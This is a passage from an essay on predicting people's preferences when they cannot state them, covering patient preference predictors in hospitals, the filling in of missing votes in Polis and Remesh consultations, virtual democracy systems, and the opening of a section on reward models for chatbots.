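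In Sharadin's medical version, a patient has written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly the circumstances she is now in. Her doctors provide the care anyway, because 99.94% of people like her prefer it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, but it is surprisingly hard to say what she could complain about. People can be wrong about their own preferences, so if the statistics are good enough, ignoring the directive makes it more likely that she gets what she really wants.

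Sharadin considers two explanations of why this still seems wrong. One is that the doctors violate the patient's autonomy by treating her preferences as if her age, sex and education had caused them, when she formed them for reasons of her own. The other is that the practice sounds insulting but isn't wrong. Suppose a guest takes wine to a dinner because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may feel stereotyped, but the guest only wanted to bring something the host would like, and has not assumed that the radio gave her the taste for it. Sharadin leans towards this second explanation, but concludes only that anyone who thinks naked statistics are a problem in court should worry about them in hospital too.

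The example of the directive may not support a general objection to statistics. Funer and Hempeler quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". On this view, the patient used her directive to make a decision, and the doctors wrong her by overruling it, however good their evidence about her preferences. That is enough to explain her complaint, but it doesn't apply to S, who never made a decision for anyone to overrule.

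Hospitals also differ from courts in having no neutral outcome. If Jane's evidence isn't good enough, she loses and Blue Bus pays nothing, but S's doctors have to continue feeding her or stop, however weak the evidence about her is. One worry about courts does apply to hospitals, though. A court that relied on the 99% figure would make Blue Bus pay for every accident, including those that Red Bus caused. A predictor's mistakes likewise all fall on the same group, because it picks the wrong treatment for all eight men in 100 who prefer the second one.

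### The patient's own reasons

Some critics object to the kind of information a predictor uses. Earp and colleagues describe a strict version of this view, in which people deciding for a patient may use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have taken into account.

*Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak, and he has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that black patients consistently prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether the doctors should conclude that Mr T would want a feeding tube and an operation to open his airway.

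Many people would hesitate to decide on those grounds, though they might be happy to consider a patient's religion. A preference for American football over basketball could turn out to predict end-of-life wishes just as well, but hardly anyone would want a life-or-death decision to depend on it. Sharadin also imagines that victims of domestic abuse are less likely to want palliative care because they believe they deserve to suffer. An accurate predictor would then recommend less pain relief for them. There is no agreed principle for choosing which facts to use or how to weight them, so two reasonable models could make different predictions about what Mr T would want. Sharadin tentatively suggests giving both predictions equal weight as evidence, but if they conflict, Mr T's doctors will have little more guidance than they had before.

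Earp and colleagues reply that, on the strict view, ordinary relatives would also fail to respect patients' autonomy. Suppose a daughter correctly reports, after a recent conversation with her father, that he would refuse a treatment, but she does not know why. Nobody would accuse her of failing to respect his autonomy. This is a good answer to the demand that a predictor understand a patient's reasons. But the daughter is relying on something her father told her, so the example supports a predictor that uses the patient's own words more than one that uses his race.

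In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the population-based predictor against six objections about autonomy. One objection is that only the family should decide. They reply that giving families a claim of their own over a patient's treatment, regardless of what the patient wanted, would radically change current practice in many countries. If the objection is instead that patients want their families involved, the family can consult the predictor and still decide. They also report that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. In their view, a predictor is most useful when there is no other way of finding this out. Mr T is in that position, but doctors also know little about him beyond his demographic details.

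People may care how their treatment is chosen as well as which treatment they get. Mainz (2022) argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that this counts against using a predictor. Someone might not want strangers to work out her wishes from her race, or from what she posted online at nineteen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if they became incapacitated, and 15.2% were opposed. Using a predictor on everyone because most people want it would again mean guessing that each patient wants what the majority wants.

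Other patients want a relative to decide, even if the relative may misjudge what they would choose. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) pools four studies and estimates that 54% of heart failure patients want a relative to decide, but the average means little because one study found 2% and the others more than 57%. A woman who says "let my husband decide" gives him authority even if he guesses wrong, as Ana did with her colleague.

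### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor to meet some of these objections. Its designers would take a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller collection of text from the patient: emails, blog posts, medical records, answers to questions about treatment, and perhaps shopping history. Doctors could then use the model to predict what the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision.

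A personalised predictor is most attractive for people with unusual wishes. A population-based predictor is right about S only if she wants what most women of her age and background want. A model trained on her own writing might find that she would want the feeding tube even if most of them would not. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the same answer would have agreed with them.

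*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that such a model is useless no matter what the patient left behind. Its predictions are supposed to be accurate and to rest on the patient's own values rather than on correlations among other people. Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

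Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a chat that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. Her family can read the message, so they don't need a model. Training a model on it would lose information, such as when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns in other people's text, and the answer may be in Alice's style. Her family can't tell from the answer whether it is based on something she wrote about the question or only on those patterns.

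People are often inconsistent, and in a third version Alice's messages conflict. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Lately she has told a friend she has doubts, but has hidden them from her family because she fears their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the view that appears most often. This resembles majority amplification, except that the majority is Alice's own earlier messages.

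Marchegiani would instead build a retriever that searches Alice's messages for anything relevant and shows her exact words, with the date and source, sorted into evidence for and against treatment. Her family and doctors would decide what to make of them. A list of conflicting remarks would comfort the family less than one clear answer. Alice and anyone who had written to her would also lose some privacy, because a search for her views on life support could turn up unrelated secrets, such as an affair.

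Retrieval still involves some guessing. In Marchegiani's sample output, the program lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Neither is about life support. A person can be willing to donate her organs after death and still want doctors to do everything to keep her alive. But because the family can see what Alice wrote, they can reject the program's interpretation. They could hardly do that if a fine-tuned model gave them an answer without the evidence.

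A patient's exact words are not necessarily instructions either. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) cites an ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations can't automatically count as an expressed wish. Alice was talking to a friend about a case in the news, and she may have meant what she said without intending anyone to act on it.

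Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defended their proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), published a month before Marchegiani's paper. Their paper doesn't mention the retriever, but it contains a possible answer to the dilemma. A personalised model's predictions could come with reasons, such as a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. People could then judge whether the reasons were good.

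That would make the model much more useful, but language models sometimes invent things, so the family would have to find the email to check the reason. Marchegiani points out that there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular item in its training data, so they would need a search tool. If it found the email, they could read that instead of the model's answer.

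The two sides agree more about what to do before anyone falls ill. Earp and colleagues welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that the model could draft an advance directive while the person is still competent, for her to correct and approve. Each imputed preference would then become an expressed one, and the dilemma would disappear because she could say where the model was wrong. Funer and Hempeler also want software to help people record their wishes. Earp and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to plan ahead, and a review they cite found no evidence that such planning affected end-of-life decisions.

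### Weak and scattered evidence

Marchegiani's dilemma is convincing when a patient either said something clear about treatment or said nothing relevant. Many people's messages fall in between. Alice might never have mentioned life support, but have written over the years that she hated being in hospital, that she walked ten miles every Sunday, and that she would rather sell her house than have her son look after her. Each remark gives a little evidence of what she would want, but a search for "life support" might return none of them.

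Suppose there are ten such remarks, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. If 35% of people would refuse, the odds that Alice would refuse start at 35 to 65. Ten independent remarks multiply those odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability of refusal to 97%. So remarks that are weak evidence individually can together support a confident prediction.

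But one person's remarks are rarely independent. If all ten reflect the same love of walking, they provide little more evidence than one. One remark raises the probability that Alice would refuse only to 45%, so the best guess is still that she would accept. A model that treated the ten as separate evidence would be very confident that she would refuse, and it would probably be wrong.

In principle, Marchegiani's objection that the model is unhelpful need not apply to scattered evidence, at least as far as accuracy goes. Such evidence does less well by her other standard, because although Alice wrote the remarks, the figure of 1.5 comes from other people. Only their answers can show how a love of walking relates to refusing life support. But even a plain statement needs some interpretation of this kind. A doctor who takes "attached to a machine" to include a feeding tube relies on what people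 usually mean by the phrase. The difference is one of degree and depends on how much the patient's own words contribute to the prediction.

Results so far are mixed on whether language models can use such evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, an older model, some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a further experiment, it was right 53% of the time with five sample answers and 64% with ten, and more than ten barely helped. The samples were direct answers to similar questions, which are much better evidence than remarks about walking. The model also did better when the options differed more obviously, so it was probably least reliable on close decisions.

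*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is less encouraging. Language models given a person's earlier choices about which patient should receive a kidney hardly got better at predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose and 76% when they could remain undecided, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. However, the examples were in the models' prompts, and fine-tuning might work better. The interview-based simulations that both sides of this debate cite predicted answers to general surveys, not treatment choices.

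### Finding the errors

Most guesses about preferences can eventually be checked against some evidence, as when Ruth comes to the counter and buys pears. Earp and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that every obvious check fails for S. She left no record of what she wanted, and she can't answer now. If her doctors stop feeding her, she will die without telling anyone whether they were right. If they continue and she somehow recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before her injury.

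Researchers therefore test their methods on competent people, as in the Swiss study. These tests can show whether a model predicts people's answers better than their partners do and, if results are reported for each group, which groups it predicts poorly. But they can't show that people would choose the same treatment when they were actually ill. Respondents may also give answers that make them look brave or considerate, and they may differ from the people who will need the predictor. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* warns that its survey may under-represent people in very poor health or in nursing homes.

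Earp and colleagues suggest adding people who are about to lose capacity. A model would predict their wishes from earlier data, and researchers would compare the prediction with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it. The answers given before the loss are probably the best evidence available, because these patients are facing a real illness.

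Answers after recovery are harder to use. Suppose doctors follow a predictor, treating patients who it predicts would want treatment and letting the others die. Everyone who recovers will come from the first group. Some may say they would have refused, which reveals one kind of mistake. But patients who were wrongly allowed to die cannot report the other kind. Their answers are not missing at random, because the predictor's own decisions removed them. Survivors may also be glad to be alive and forget that they would once have refused, which would hide some mistakes of the first kind too.

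Wishes also change without any injury. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. No method can be expected to predict patients' answers much more accurately than the patients themselves repeat them when asked again. If a patient's wishes have changed, a model could reproduce what she said last year and be wrong about what she would say today.

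### Whether there was an answer to find

These tests depend on there being a correct answer to compare the prediction with. For substituted judgment, that answer is what the patient would have chosen if she had been able to. Someone who has refused blood transfusions all her life for religious reasons would almost certainly refuse one now, however a doctor put the question. In her case, there is a fact about what she would choose that a predictor can get right or wrong.

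S may be different, because asking what she would choose if she were competent means imagining her awake and able to think about a condition in which she could do neither. As with hypothetical consent, her answer may depend on how someone asks her. If she would refuse the feeding tube in every version of the conversation, her family can reasonably say that she would have refused. But there may be no single answer to what she would choose if she would refuse after talking to her husband and accept after talking to her parents.

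A prediction of "60% likely to refuse" could then mean either that S had a settled view that the model can't identify with certainty, or that she had no settled view and would have refused in about six of ten such conversations. More data could reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. It is also hard to tell the two apart with a held-out test, because survey respondents have to choose an answer even if they had no opinion until they read the question.

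Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Schwan that a predictor should aim at the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would definitely have chosen a different one. In their example, a patient's terror of needles would have made her refuse an intravenous drug. Doctors shouldn't withhold it for that reason now that she is unconscious.

That is sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Earp and colleagues also propose measuring accuracy by comparing predictions with what competent people say they would choose. A model that correctly predicted the refusal would pass that test but recommend the wrong treatment, while one that recommended the drug, as its designers wanted, would fail. To score the predictor properly, someone would have to decide which of a person's choices express deep values and which come from fear, and the difference is not always obvious.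 S's family might call her dread of dependence a phobia, while she might have said that avoiding dependence was what she cared about most.

If S had no settled view, her husband and her parents can disagree about her without either side being mistaken, and doctors can't resolve the disagreement by finding a better predictor. The doctors would do better to ask which treatment would benefit her, or whom she would have trusted to decide.

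## Public consultations: predicting votes nobody cast

Unlike S, who couldn't tell her doctors what she wanted, participants in an online consultation can speak for themselves, but the organisers often have to guess how they would have voted on most of the proposals. Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, and Remesh, a similar commercial one, let participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The votes form a table of preferences by participant and statement.

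In 2015, volunteer programmers and activists in Taiwan used Polis to ask the public how the country should regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 comments. The participants split into one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance. The consultation helped shape the rules that followed.

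### Why most of the votes are missing

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, calculate that the average participant in the Uber consultation voted on about 10.6 of the 197 comments, or roughly 5%. Bigger consultations leave even more blanks. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, include one on the future of Europe in which 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals. That is about 16 votes each, so 99.6% of the cells are empty. Someone who spent five seconds on each proposal would need six hours to vote on them all. (Their figures for the Uber consultation imply about 26 votes each instead of 10.6, which still leaves 87% of its table empty.)

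Votes are also missing because participants come and go while others are still adding proposals, as Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Someone who votes on the first morning and never returns will miss every proposal added later.

Polis also chooses which comments to show each person. It picks them at random, but gives each comment a probability proportional to

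[*A* × (1 − *P*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

Here *A* is the estimated share of voters who agreed with the comment, and *P* is the share who passed on it. *E* measures how much a vote on the comment helps to place someone on a map of opinions, and *N* is the number of votes it has received. The last factor favors new comments, starting at 9 and falling to 2 after 15 votes. Polis squares the result, so it shows a comment with 80% support four times as often as an otherwise equal comment with 40% support. Unpopular comments therefore collect fewer votes. The Uber consultation took place before Polis had this feature.

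This selection depends only on recorded votes, so on its own it would leave the other votes missing at random, in Rubin's sense, and an analyst who knew the formula could allow for it. But participants also decide when to stop. If someone closes the page because a comment offends them, their disagreement goes unrecorded, and that vote is missing not at random.

### What averages do to someone who rarely votes

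Polis records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes other people cast on that comment. It then compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides the people into two to five opinion groups.

Suppose a town consults nine residents about its high street. Six want to ban cars and build a cycle lane, and oppose adding parking or making it cheaper. Two want the opposite. The ninth, Farid, agrees with those two about everything, but has time to vote on only one proposal.

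| | Ban cars | Cycle lane | More parking | Cheaper parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six people | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each of two people | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Farid's vote | | | 1 | |
| Farid after filling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The eight people who voted on banning cars have an average vote of (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5, so Farid's missing vote is filled in as 0.5, although his real view is −1. The squared differences between his filled row and the rows of the other voters, summed across the columns, total 4.75 for the group of six and 6.75 for the group of two. The filled table therefore puts Farid closer to the six, who disagreed with him on the only proposal he voted on.

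Small and colleagues know about this problem, and Polis corrects for it by multiplying each person's distance from the centre of the map by √(*C* ÷ *C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of comments and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Farid voted on one of the four comments, so his distance is multiplied by √(4 ÷ 1) = 2, which brings him closer to the two people he agrees with. This works because his one vote was a good guide to his other views. If he had wanted both more parking and a cycle lane, the correction would have exaggerated his differences from the six.

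The correction can also be too strong, because Polis tends to show people informative comments first, so their early votes reveal a lot about their views. Small and colleagues call the method "somewhat ad hoc". They also disclosed a bug that treated comments removed by moderators as if people had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated consultations.

In practice, Polis would have left Farid out because it removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven comments. In the Uber analysis, the organisers removed these participants and about half of the comments, which left 1,238 people. More than a third of those who took part were therefore missing from the map.

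Polis uses the filled-in averages to sort people into groups, but it counts only real votes when working out how many people in each group agreed with a comment. To find common ground, it multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. With two groups, a comment with 60% support in each scores 0.36, while one with 90% in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18. This calculation still includes a small guess, because Polis adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted before dividing the first by the second, so a group in which nobody has voted on a comment counts as half in favour of it.

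Remesh goes further and predicts each missing vote individually. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, by Konya, Qiu and colleagues, introduced its model, STUMP, in 2022. STUMP combines hidden factors, like those used to predict film ratings, with a language model's representation of each statement, so it can use a statement's wording as well as the votes on it. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Remesh reports that 75% to 80% of its predictions are correct. Remesh uses the predictions to select statements with support across demographic groups. A language model condenses these statements, experts review the result, and the participants vote on it.

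### Accurate votes and distorted results

An organiser usually cares more about what the participants think as a group than about any one person's vote, but errors in predicted votes don't always cancel out in the total. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support with one that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support. A platform looking for common ground might choose the second, because at least 30% of each party supports it, compared with only 10% of Republicans for the first.

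Suppose the parties are the same size and only a tenth of their members vote on each statement. If a crude model fills in each missing vote with the statement's overall average, the first statement will seem to have 48.5% support among Democrats and 41.5% among Republicans. The second will seem to have between 32% and 33% in both parties. The platform would then choose the first statement as common ground, although only one Republican in ten supports it.

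Lequeu and colleagues tested how far this happens with real methods. They used 14 consultations from three platforms (seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org), the smallest with 126 participants. They counted only agree and disagree votes. They split the votes at random, using 70% to train each model, 15% to tune it and 15% to test it.

They measured accuracy by averaging the share of "agree" votes and the share of "disagree" votes that a model predicted correctly. A model that always predicts "agree" therefore scores only 50%, however common agreement is. They then measured the effect on the consultation's results in three ways.

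The first measure checks approval rates. For each proposal, Lequeu and colleagues used the votes cast to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the approval rate among all participants. If 16 of 20 voters approved of a proposal, the range runs from about 58% to 92%. A method passes on a proposal if the approval rate in its completed table falls within the range. The range should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, so a good method should pass on about 95% of proposals.

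Group distortion is the gap between a group's predicted and actual approval of a proposal. For each proposal, Lequeu and colleagues took the largest gap for any group, then averaged these gaps across proposals, because a large error about one group is enough to create a false impression of agreement. Checking only that a model is equally accurate for every group could miss this. If one group supports a plan that another opposes, a model that predicts 50% support in both can be equally wrong about each while hiding their disagreement.

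To measure community stability, they took people who had voted at least ten times, grouped them by their actual votes, then grouped them again using the completed table. A score of 100 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

| Method | How it predicts a vote | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | From people who voted alike, or from proposals that drew similar votes | High accuracy, but the worst results on almost all the distortion and fairness measures |
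| Nearest neighbour | Copies the person's own vote on the proposal with the most similar text | Limited accuracy and the least stable communities, but good on approval rates and group distortion |
| Factorisation | From hidden factors | The lowest group distortion |
| STUMP | From hidden factors and the proposal's text | Slightly below the best accuracy, with much less distortion |
| Graph neural network | From the network of people and proposals that the votes connect | The highest accuracy, but fifth on approval rates and communities and sixth on group distortion |

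They also tried giving a language model a person's other votes, but only on three consultations, because the one on Europe would have required about 250 million predictions.

Accuracy was a poor guide to the other measures. It explained only 5% of the variation in the approval-rate score, 14% in community stability and 13% in distortion between political groups. No method gave statistically plausible approval rates for 95% of the proposals in any consultation. The lowest average group distortion was 21.7 percentage points, and the best average score for community stability was 22.9 out of 100. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is good enough for democratic use.

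More votes per person would solve only some of these problems. When the researchers showed the models between one and 16 votes from each participant, accuracy rose and group distortion fell as the number of votes increased, but the approval-rate and stability scores hardly changed.

### How much the benchmark can show

These results are a strong reason not to judge a method by its accuracy alone, but some of the numbers are hard to interpret. The group-distortion figure comes from only three consultations, because the others had no data on age, politics or similar attributes. In two of them, proposals received about six votes each on average, which leaves less than one vote per proposal in the test set. The measure covers only proposals that met an eligibility rule, but where a group has very few test votes, one wrong prediction can still shift its approval by tens of points. The third, a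 German consultation on taxation, had 25 proposals with about 650 votes each, so its figures should be more reliable.

Low community stability may not always be caused by the model either. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix*, which explains the organisation's Polis software, maintains that software can find meaningful patterns even though many participants never see many of the comments. If that is wrong, some of the original groups may have resulted from which comments each participant happened to see, and a method that failed to reproduce those groups did no harm. The benchmark can't distinguish this from the loss of a real community.

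The approval-rate test also has a weakness, because it treats the people who voted on a proposal as a random sample of all participants. Suppose a proposal for cheaper parking was shown mostly to drivers, and 80% of them approved. If 50% of all participants would have approved, a method that correctly predicted 50% could fail. A method can also pass without distinguishing between participants. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that proposal, which leaves every approval rate unchanged and would pass on every proposal. Lequeu and colleagues didn't include that method in their comparison.

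The accuracy scores and group-distortion figures come from tests in which the researchers hid a random selection of the votes people had cast. As with other held-out tests, a model could predict these votes well and still be wrong about proposals that Polis rarely shows or that drive people away.

A consultation platform could check this more easily than a radio station, because it already decides what participants see. It could choose, completely at random, two of the first ten proposals it shows each person and compare the person's votes on those two with the predictions. Some people would still leave before answering, but the platform would have a record of which proposals they had left unanswered.

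### Whose vote it is

Even an accurate prediction may not be an acceptable substitute for a vote. Grossi notes that filling in the table may be objectionable in a democracy because it attributes attitudes to participants that they did not explicitly agree to. If the town published the completed table, it would be reporting that Farid was half in favour of banning cars, which he never said, even if he turned out to be happy with the result.

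The objection resembles the one about overruling an advance directive. A vote is evidence of what someone wants, but it also gives them a share of control over the outcome. A correct prediction of Farid's vote provides that evidence but gives him no control, since he might have changed his mind, abstained or voted tactically.

Revel and Pénigaud add that voters in an election can see how officials count their votes and that every vote counts equally. People can't see this when a complex model infers their preferences, so they can't give informed consent to the process or easily challenge its result. Revel and Pénigaud also don't think there is a single collective will for a better model to discover, because people may vote differently in public and in secret, and different ways of counting the same rankings can produce different winners. For these reasons, they oppose making the predictions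 binding.

However, leaving cells blank can silence people who saw few proposals. If organisers just count the votes, someone who voted on 200 proposals has 40 times as many votes as someone who voted on five. Small and colleagues report that some people vote hundreds or thousands of times. People who have less free time, or who arrived before the proposals they cared about were posted, have less influence on the totals. Polis leaves some of them off the map because it requires at least seven votes.

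Konya and colleagues give a practical reason for predicting votes. With their method, the number of questions each person has to answer doesn't grow with the number of participants or proposals. A consultation could therefore cover thousands of proposals without favouring people who can spend all day on it.

This is a good argument against ignoring people who vote rarely, but predicted votes don't necessarily give them an equal say. Farid's completed row is as long as everyone else's, but three of its four entries come from other people. A more sophisticated model would also have to use the votes of people who voted more often to infer what his one vote implies. If frequent voters who want more parking also tend to want lower taxes, the model may predict that Farid does too.

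Organisers can also learn what a group thinks without assigning a vote to each member. Pollsters estimate national support for a policy from a random sample, without predicting how any particular person outside the sample would have answered. If Polis showed each proposal to a random sample of participants, it could estimate approval rates in the same way.

For harder tasks, such as selecting a short list of comments that represents everybody, a consultation platform could choose its questions more cleverly. If 51% of participants support one set of comments and 49% support another, a list of the most popular comments will contain only comments from the first set. This amplifies the majority even though every vote is real. Halpern and colleagues propose a minimum standard for a list of *k* comments: if at least 1/*k* of the participants all approve of the same comment, at least one of them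 should approve of something on the list.

Their method uses the answers so far to decide which comments to show the next participants. In simulations based on 13 Polis consultations, each person voted on 20 comments. The best version met a stronger standard, which requires more comments for larger groups, in 83% of cases. Most of the real votes were missing, however, so the researchers filled them in by matrix factorisation before running the simulations. The evidence that the method works therefore depends on imputed votes, although the method does not need them in use.

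*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach but aims for as many people as possible to approve of at least one statement on the list. This favours small groups more, since a second statement for the majority adds nothing once its members have one they approve of. The number of questions the method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements. Neither approach can identify opinion groups as Polis does, so there is still some reason to predict individual votes, at least to draw a map that participants can look at and correct.

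### Predicting a ranking, then asking

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, also predicts preferences, but it lets people vote before it settles on a result. It helps a small group write a statement that its members can all support. Revel and Pénigaud describe how it works:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
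3. A separate model for each participant predicts how they would rank the drafts. It relies on their written opinion and on rankings they gave earlier on an unrelated issue.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the options in pairs.
5. The participants rank the top four drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
6. They write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system goes through the drafting, prediction and voting again.

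The imputed rankings therefore narrow the field to four finalists. If the model for one participant is badly wrong, she can still rank those four as she likes and then criticise the winner. Her real ranking also provides a check on the predicted one, whereas Polis and Remesh have no such check for votes that nobody casts.

The check covers only the four drafts that the predictions favoured. If the predictions wrongly ruled out a draft that everyone would have liked, nobody will rank it or know it existed. Participants can partly make up for this by asking for changes, but they have to think of those changes themselves. The designers could test the filter by occasionally adding a randomly chosen draft to the four.

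This approach is hard to use on a large scale because it needs earlier rankings from every participant and a separate model for each. The groups in the experiments averaged about five people, compared with thousands in a Polis consultation. A related system, Generative Social Choice, predicts how much people would like each statement and picks a set that represents the whole group. On average, participants rated these statements about as highly as ones a language model had written directly, though the predictions may still help ensure that minorities have a statement that represents them.

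### Letting the models vote

Virtual democracy replaces the participants' final vote with predicted votes. Researchers use each person's past answers to build a model of their preferences, then use the models to predict how the participants would vote on each new case. This is useful when decisions are too frequent or too urgent for a real vote.

In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues built such a system from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They used the choices of 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as the number of people who would die and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged these weights to produce a single model, which could choose between outcomes that no visitor had seen. They presented it as a proof of concept.

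Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a real charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which sends surplus food to organisations that help people in need. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations compared pairs of recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers built a model for each participant, who could inspect it and compare it with rules they had written themselves. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, the system recommends those that rank highest overall, and a member of staff makes the decision. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

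Lee's participants knew what their answers were for, and helped to build the models that would vote for them. Their role was much closer to authorising a representative than that of the Moral Machine's visitors, who answered puzzles about imaginary accidents. Probably few of those visitors thought they were helping to write rules for real cars. But even an authorised model can become outdated. If a volunteer comes to think that distance matters less than poverty, the model will keep voting the old way until somebody asks the volunteer again.

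All these models make mistakes, so the choice of voting rule matters. Anson Kahng and colleagues (2019) looked for rules that usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's real ones. They proved that the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every ranking, is robust in this sense. They also proved that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities is not. These rules follow the majority's preference between each pair of options whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking.

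An example with four options and 100 people shows why. Suppose 51 people rank the options A, B, C, D and the other 49 rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each other option by 51 to 49, so a pairwise-majority rule chooses A. The Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, chooses B by 249 points to A's 153. Now suppose the models swap A and B in their predictions for ten of the 51 people. Only 41 people then seem to prefer A to B, so the pairwise-majority rule chooses B instead. The Borda count still chooses B, by 259 points to 143.

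A voting rule can be robust without choosing correctly, since a majority in this example actually prefers A to B. The proof also assumes that the models make independent random errors around each person's true ranking. If they make the same error about everyone in a minority, the errors will add up, and the Borda count could consistently choose the wrong option.

Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton found a different problem with the Moral Machine system in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They studied a population of two groups, with everyone in the same group agreeing. Even if the models are perfect, averaging their weights gives the minority less than its proportional share of the cases on which the groups disagree. Its share shrinks further as the groups' values diverge.

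Suppose 70% of people care only about saving the most lives, and 30% care only about whether the victims obeyed the law. The average model gives the first consideration a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. If the cases cover every combination of the two evenly, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree. If the groups' values are nearly opposite, with weight vectors 150 degrees apart, that share falls to about 12.5%. This majority amplification occurs even when the imputed preferences are all correct.

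Feffer and colleagues also considered what happens if people exaggerate their answers to influence the average. Sometimes there is no stable outcome, because one group can always gain by changing its answers again. In any stable outcome where each group sticks to one set of answers, the majority wins every dispute.

A defender could reply that ordinary majority voting is even harsher, since a united 30% would lose every dispute to a united 70%. But real minorities can bargain, for example by trading support on one issue for help on another that matters more to them, and they can try to change people's minds. Neither can happen when models vote separately on each case. Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative in which one person is picked at random for each case and that person's preferences are followed, which would give the minority its way in 30% of disputes on average. A food charity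 that makes thousands of similar decisions could reasonably use this method, but it would be much harder to defend in a car, where a pedestrian's life could depend on whose model the computer drew.

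## Chatbots trained on predicted user preferences

The models that vote for a food charity represent people who helped to build them, but a chatbot company has to predict how people it has never met would judge answers that nobody has written yet. It usually starts by paying raters to read a request, such as "explain how vaccines work", with two possible replies, and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that can score any answer to any request, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

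The raters' choices are expressed preferences, and the reward model infers the rest. In a preference table with a column for every possible answer, almost every cell would be empty. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chatbot may have a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments and handle 2,048 of them at a time. The number of possible texts then has more than 9,000 digits, so no program could learn separate scores for each column, as it can for films. A reward model instead bases its scores on features of the text, so similar answers get similar scores even if no rater saw them.

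An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it attributes the same preference to every user, including people like the raters who chose the lower-scoring answer.

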